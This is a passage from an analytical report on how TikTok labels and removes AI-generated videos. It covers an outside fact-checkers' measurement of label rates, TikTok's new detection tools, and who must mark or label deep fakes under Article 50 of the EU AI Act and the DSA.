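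The average number of views per removed video fell from about 8,800 in the first half of 2025 to about 3,000 in the second half, which looks encouraging. TikTok may have been catching videos earlier, or it may have started removing many videos with few views that it used to ignore. The averages are approximate because TikTok sorts videos by where people posted them and views by where people watched.

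Under Commitment 15, TikTok reported that it had trained moderators to find and remove deceptive AI content faster, and that it had carried out a "thorough assessment" of how effective its AI policies were. The results might answer the question that the counts leave open, but TikTok did not include them in its response under the commitment.

### A Polexit network in TikTok's own report

In the same PDF, TikTok's list of covert influence operations includes a network of 14 accounts with 35,929 followers that used AI-generated personas to promote Poland's withdrawal from the EU. TikTok doesn't name the accounts, but its description closely matches the channel that Poland complained about in the dispute over the Polexit videos.

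TikTok assessed that the network operated from Poland and targeted a Polish audience. The Polish government had called the videos undoubtedly Russian. Both claims can be true, because people in Poland could have worked for someone in Russia, but TikTok's entry does not mention Russia. In its previous report, TikTok did name Russia as the base of another network, so it evidently attributes networks to Russia when it thinks the evidence supports doing so.

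TikTok lists the case as an influence operation, and the main offence was that a group of accounts hid who was behind them. Viewers would have learned from labels on the videos that the women were synthetic, but not who had invented them. TikTok did not measure how many people saw the network's videos, so the entry doesn't show how much the removal achieved.

### An outside test of the labels

The most useful independent evidence is *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback produced with fact-checkers and researchers from several European countries. The study covered six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain during October 2025, within the half-year in which TikTok counted 22.3 million automatic labels.

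The team searched for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half the keywords were neutral, and the rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation. The team then drew 500 posts per platform and country at random from the results, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times more likely to enter the sample than one with 10,000. Professional fact-checkers judged whether each post was false or misleading. If it was, they recorded whether it contained AI-generated images or video and whether it carried a visible label.

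About 25% of the sampled TikTok posts contained misinformation, and 24% of those contained AI-generated material. Science Feedback reports that 14% of these AI-generated posts had a label, compared with 1.8% on Facebook and 0.9% on YouTube. It found no labels on such posts from the other platforms.

The three platform percentages are most likely shares of all the AI-generated misinformation in the study, not of the posts on each platform. The study gives 16.5% as the share labelled across all platforms together, which is higher than the figure for any single platform. A pooled share can't be higher than the highest platform share. The three figures also add up to 16.7%, which is close to the pooled figure.

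If so, TikTok's real labelling rate was higher than 14%. The sample's 2,000 TikTok posts would have included about 120 misleading AI posts, and applying the study's percentages to the other platforms gives about 200 across all platforms. Fourteen per cent of 200 is 28 labelled posts, or 23% of TikTok's 120. On either reading, more than three quarters of the misleading AI posts on TikTok had no label, but TikTok did much better than YouTube.

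The test has other limits, and they pull in different directions:

- It covers only misinformation. People who post misleading videos have less reason to disclose AI than people who post harmless ones, so the label rate for all realistic AI video could be higher.
- The fact-checkers identified AI by eye. They would have missed the most convincing fakes, and a label makes a fake easier to spot, so the true rate for misleading videos could be lower.
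- They counted any post with AI-generated elements. TikTok's rule covers realistic scenes, so some of the unlabelled posts may not have needed a label.
- About 120 posts is a small number, from one month and four countries, and 57% of TikTok's AI-generated misinformation was about health. The result may not carry over to election videos in Germany or Romania.

These limits make the exact percentage uncertain, but the error would have to be very large for the study to show that the labels work well on misleading videos. In November 2025, before the study came out, TikTok gave a general explanation for missing labels: they can disappear when people edit or re-upload a video elsewhere. That is true of metadata, but it doesn't excuse failures by TikTok's detection models, which are meant to find AI content that arrives without metadata.

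TikTok has every video and view count, so it could use a random sample, weighted by views, to measure what share of realistic AI videos are labelled. Science Feedback made a similar measurement from outside the company, after TikTok gave it access to a data interface but not the random sample of posts it had requested.

### Tools added since the study

Both the study and the reported counts predate August 2026, when Article 50 began to apply, and TikTok has changed its tools since. On 20 November 2026 it introduced a likeness detection tool that lets politicians and accounts with a large reach find and report AI-generated content. The rollout is worldwide but gradual, according to News.at's *Tiktok führt Werkzeug zum Erkennen von KI-Desinformation ein* (2026). Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026) describes politicians as the intended users.

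The tool should help a minister whose face appears in a fake endorsement. It is less useful against invented people, such as the women in the Polexit videos and many of the fake doctors in health videos, because there is no real person's likeness to match. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* describes both the impersonation of real doctors and the use of fictitious ones as a growing trend.

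A second new tool lets any user check whether a video is AI-generated. *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (Chen, 2026) reports that it works only on content made in the apps of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance. The tool goes some way towards the provenance tools that TikTok declined to promise under Commitment 20, but it won't detect videos that someone makes with another company's generator to deceive voters.

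## Working out who must mark or label under Article 50 of the AI Act

A realistic AI video without a label breaks TikTok's own rules, whoever posted it, but it breaks the AI Act only if someone involved had a duty under Article 50. That duty depends on who offered the generator, who used it and for what purpose. TikTok can be a provider, a deployer or neither, and its role can differ between videos that look identical in the feed.

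### What providers and deployers have to do

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their generator's output in machine-readable form and to make sure that people can detect the mark. A provider that embeds a watermark but gives nobody the means to read it has not complied, according to the European Commission's final guidelines of 20 July 2026. The detection tool must be available to anyone who may come across the content, and must give a result that a person can understand. In a generated video, the provider must mark both the picture and the sound.

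Standard editing, such as reducing noise, correcting colours or blurring a face, is exempt from the marking duty. The Commission expects a mark if the software replaces a face, changes a person's body shape or skin colour, or shows a realistic event that never happened. So the duty covers a TikTok AI effect that slims the person in a selfie, but not an effect that slightly brightens the picture.

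Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes. Article 50(5) requires them to do so clearly and no later than each viewer's first exposure. A notice shown only at the start of a video is not enough if viewers are likely to miss the start.

The legal definition of a deep fake refers to "existing" people, things and events, but the Commission reads that word broadly enough to include a person who could plausibly exist. The synthetic women in the Polexit videos would therefore count, although they portray nobody in particular, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. A video can be a deep fake even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. It can also qualify if it would fool only children or older people, as long as they are foreseeably part of the audience.

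Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose a deep fake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. This lighter rule applies only if the audience can tell what kind of work it is. If a video mixes information with creativity, the ordinary labelling rule applies.

### A private person posts a deep fake

Suppose a retired teacher uses a generator from a company other than TikTok to make a realistic video of the local mayor taking a bribe, and posts it on TikTok as a private individual. The company that offers the generator must mark the file. The teacher does not have to label the video, because the AI Act does not impose deployer duties on people engaged in purely personal, non-professional activity. TikTok only distributes the video and had no say in how the teacher used the generator, so it is not a deployer either.

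The AI Act therefore does not require anyone to show viewers a label, although a label would be most useful on this kind of video. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but this encouragement does not make platforms liable if they fail to do so.

The Commission seems to have considered a narrower exemption for personal use. Under its draft of 8 May 2026, someone who shared a deep fake of a local mayor on social media to criticise policy could not rely on the exemption, according to a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird published by Conventus Law (2026). heise online's *AI Transparency* likewise reported that private content spread on social platforms would need a label if it "can influence political opinion". The final version instead lists deep fakes that individuals make in a personal capacity and share on social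 media as an example of exempt use. The Commission's published answers on Article 50 take the same position.

The exemption covers only "purely personal" activity, and a political video addressed to the whole public is arguably something else. The Court of Justice could therefore still adopt the stricter reading. Until it does, a national authority that fined the teacher would be acting against the Commission's guidance.

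The exemption also excludes anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit from the activity, or who acts on behalf of a business or another professional deployer. The people behind the Polexit accounts would have to label such videos today if they ran the accounts as paid work, but not if they were unpaid enthusiasts acting for themselves. The accounts hid the facts an authority would need to decide which applies.

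### How far the DSA fills the gap

Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA lists prominent marking among the measures a platform may take against systemic risks, and it applies regardless of the uploader's motives. TikTok can label the teacher's video under that provision even though the teacher has no duty to label it.

Article 50(4) covers only deep fakes made or altered with AI, while Article 35(1)(k) also covers deceptive material made with any other tool, such as a face that an editor pasted into a scene by hand. Article 50(4) binds the professional user of the generator, and Article 35(1)(k) addresses the very large platform that shows the result.

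This fills the gap only in part. A deployer breaches Article 50(4) by leaving a single deep fake unlabelled, whereas TikTok's compliance with the DSA depends on its measures as a whole. The same is true of TikTok's duty to enforce its own labelling rule, which also covers hobbyists. If TikTok misses one unlabelled video from a hobbyist, normally nobody is in breach, provided the generator's provider marked the file.

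Marking by providers still matters, and the Commission explicitly links it to the risk duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. If the teacher's file arrives with its mark intact and TikTok can read it, TikTok has much less excuse for not labelling the file than if it had to guess from the picture.

An AI label does not make a video lawful. When someone reports the bribery video as defamatory, TikTok must assess it under defamation law, and whether the video is labelled should not affect the result.

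### A creator earns money from posting

A creator who regularly earns money from posting is acting professionally and is a deployer. The European Commission sets no minimum income. Monthly sponsorship income clearly qualifies and a single free product presumably does not, but many cases in between are unclear.

A creator might use a realistic synthetic influencer to try out a sponsored face cream. The Commission gives a very similar example of a video that does not qualify for the lighter artistic regime, at least where the video focuses solely on showing what the product does. The creator must therefore show a full label from the first exposure, even though the influencer is invented and the cream is real.

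The creator may use TikTok's labelling tool to comply, as long as the resulting notice is clear and distinguishable. A creator who forgets to turn the label on is still responsible, even though TikTok provides the tool, and cannot rely on the generator's hidden mark instead. The tool works only within TikTok, so a creator who posts the same file on another platform has to label it again there, unless they put the notice in the picture itself.

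When several people work on a video, the deployer is whoever decides to use the AI system and how to use it. An agency's employees are not separate deployers, and neither is a brand that orders an advertisement but leaves the use of AI to the agency. A brand that decides to put a synthetic doctor in its advertisement is different, because it has taken part in the decision that creates the duty. The duty also applies to a deployer based outside the EU who foresees an audience in the EU, and the Commission treats posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as directing it at the EU.

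### A generator carries TikTok's name

If TikTok offers a generator under its own name, TikTok is the provider and must mark the output, even if another company developed the underlying model. TikTok may use that company's marking technology, but it must still show that the result complies.

TikTok has several such tools. It offers ordinary users AI effects and an editing tool called AI Editor Pro. Advertisers, creators and agencies can use Symphony Creative Studio, which TikTok describes as an AI-powered video generator that can work from existing material or from text alone. TikTok does not appear to publish a complete list of its generators with their EU launch dates.

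Those dates determined whether a tool could use the grace period for marking. That period is over, so they now matter only for judging videos generated between August and December 2026.

TikTok has introduced its marking in stages. According to Fortune (2024), it announced in May 2024 that it would attach Content Credentials to content made on TikTok, and that they would stay on the file after download. In November 2025, TikTok (2025) announced that it would start adding the invisible watermark that "only we can read" over the coming weeks. eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* quotes the company naming AI Editor Pro as one of the tools whose output would carry the watermark. By July 2026, TikTok listed the watermark among the methods it had used to label more than 3 billion videos, according to ChannelX (2026), so the watermark is evidently in use. It is unclear from the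 phrase "TikTok tools like AI Editor Pro" whether Symphony's output also carries it.

Combining Content Credentials with a watermark is sensible, since the watermark may survive when the metadata doesn't. But a watermark that only TikTok can read would not satisfy Article 50(2) on its own, because viewers need a way to check it. TikTok's new tool for checking whether a video came from its own or ByteDance's apps may give them one. Article 50(2) allows the tool to cover only that content, since a provider has to make only its own output detectable. Other companies' detectors have similar limits. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, describes a public OpenAI tool that recognises only OpenAI's content and a public Meta scanner that looks for Meta's own watermark.

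Where TikTok's tool works matters more. People download TikTok videos and post them elsewhere, and someone who sees one on Facebook is also entitled to a means of checking it. If the tool can examine only videos inside TikTok, that person has only the Content Credentials, which may be gone by then.

Article 50 treats the person using TikTok's generator separately from TikTok. A hobbyist who makes a deep fake with AI Editor Pro doesn't have to label it, just as with any other company's tool. An advertiser who makes one with Symphony is a deployer and must label it, even if TikTok has marked the file correctly.

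### TikTok advertises itself

TikTok is a deployer when it uses AI for its own professional purposes, and the Commission gives the example of visuals for a platform's marketing. If TikTok's marketing staff generate a realistic film of a user who doesn't exist, TikTok must label it wherever the advertisement appears, including on television or a rival's platform. A film of a cartoon mascot would need no label. If the staff use TikTok's own generator to make the realistic film, TikTok is both provider and deployer, so it must mark the file and label the film.

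### TikTok and the transparency code

The voluntary transparency code has one section for providers and another for deployers. Companies can sign either section or both, but cannot pick individual commitments within a section. This makes it stricter in form than the disinformation code, which let TikTok drop the measures on provenance tools.

TikTok has not signed the code. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories as of 18 November 2026, and neither TikTok, its parent ByteDance nor ByteDance's video editor CapCut is among them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the providers' section. TikTok does not seem to have given a public reason for not signing. This is a little surprising because TikTok sits on the C2PA's steering committee, and signed metadata of the C2PA kind is one of the measures in the code.

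Not signing the code does not breach the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). But TikTok must be able to explain and document how its own measures meet the legal requirements, and in its guidelines the Commission expects it to carry out a gap analysis comparing those measures with the code's. TikTok also gives up some advantages of signing. The authorities focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and may count a signatory's efforts in its favour when they set a fine.

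TikTok has not published a gap analysis. A rough one is possible from its public statements and the summary of the code in Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026):

| Measure in the code | What TikTok has made public | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| At least two layers of machine-readable marking for video | Content Credentials and an invisible watermark | None for AI Editor Pro if both work as announced; unclear for Symphony |
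| Metadata with a digital signature and a secure time stamp | Content Credentials, which carry a signature | Probably small; TikTok would have to show the time stamp |
| A detection tool, in principle free of charge, that is hosted in the EU or can run locally | A tool that lets users check content from TikTok's and ByteDance's apps | Depends on whether it also works on files found outside TikTok |
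| Watermark detection that works across providers by 2 February 2027 | A watermark that, according to TikTok's announcement of November 2025, only TikTok can read | The largest gap, unless TikTok has opened the watermark since |

The cross-provider measure is meant to ensure that people don't have to try one company's detector after another. Freshfields says providers can do this in four ways: offer a standard interface that passes a query to the right detector, embed a publicly readable signpost that identifies the detector to use, share one detector among several companies, or use another solution that works comparably well. The signpost would probably require the least of TikTok, because TikTok could keep the watermark itself secret.

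The February date comes from the code, so TikTok cannot claim it as a right. Article 50(2) already requires interoperability as far as technically feasible. Still, an authority could hardly demand from TikTok in December what it allows signatories to finish in February. The code also adds no duties beyond those in the Act, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

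### Which authority is responsible

The Commission has described the powers of its AI Office in two ways. In its published answers, it says the AI Office is competent for AI systems built into a very large platform. In a footnote to the guidelines, it mentions only systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Under the narrower description, a national authority would oversee a TikTok generator that ran on another company's model.

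The broader description is correct under the adopted law, because Article 75(1)(b), as amended in July 2026, covers systems integrated into a designated platform, whoever made the model. The footnote cannot narrow the regulation, since the guidelines are not binding. It probably reflects the older wording of Article 75, as the Commission approved the guidelines four days before the amendment appeared in the Official Journal.

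For the four kinds of video, this gives the following result:

| Situation | Who must mark | Who must label a deep fake | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person uses another company's generator | That company | Nobody under the AI Act | AI Office if the company also made the underlying general-purpose model, otherwise usually a national authority |
| A professional creator uses another company's generator | That company | The creator | A national authority for the creator; for the company, as above |
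| Someone uses a generator built into TikTok | TikTok | The user, if acting professionally | AI Office for TikTok; a national authority for an unrelated user |
| TikTok makes its own marketing | The generator's provider, which may be TikTok | TikTok | AI Office if TikTok uses its own built-in generator; a national authority if it uses an unrelated company's |

Symphony could be a borderline case. TikTok presents it on its site for advertisers, and such a tool may or may not count as "integrated into" the platform. If it does not, the AI Office would still be competent if TikTok or another ByteDance company had developed the general-purpose model behind Symphony.

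Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. If a national authority suspects TikTok of a breach involving a built-in generator, it can refer the matter to the AI Office, which must say within four months whether it will act. The AI Office can inspect premises and order the company to explain its systems and keep documents. It must publish any decision that finds a breach or makes a company's commitments binding.

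For AI systems built into a platform, the amending law's preamble makes the DSA's risk assessments, risk-reduction measures and audits the starting point for supervision. But under the preamble, the Commission may use information obtained under the DSA or the AI Act to enforce the other law only if the company agrees. If TikTok's confidential DSA risk assessment described a fault in its watermark, the AI Office would need TikTok's consent to use that description as evidence, or would have to obtain the facts again with its own powers.
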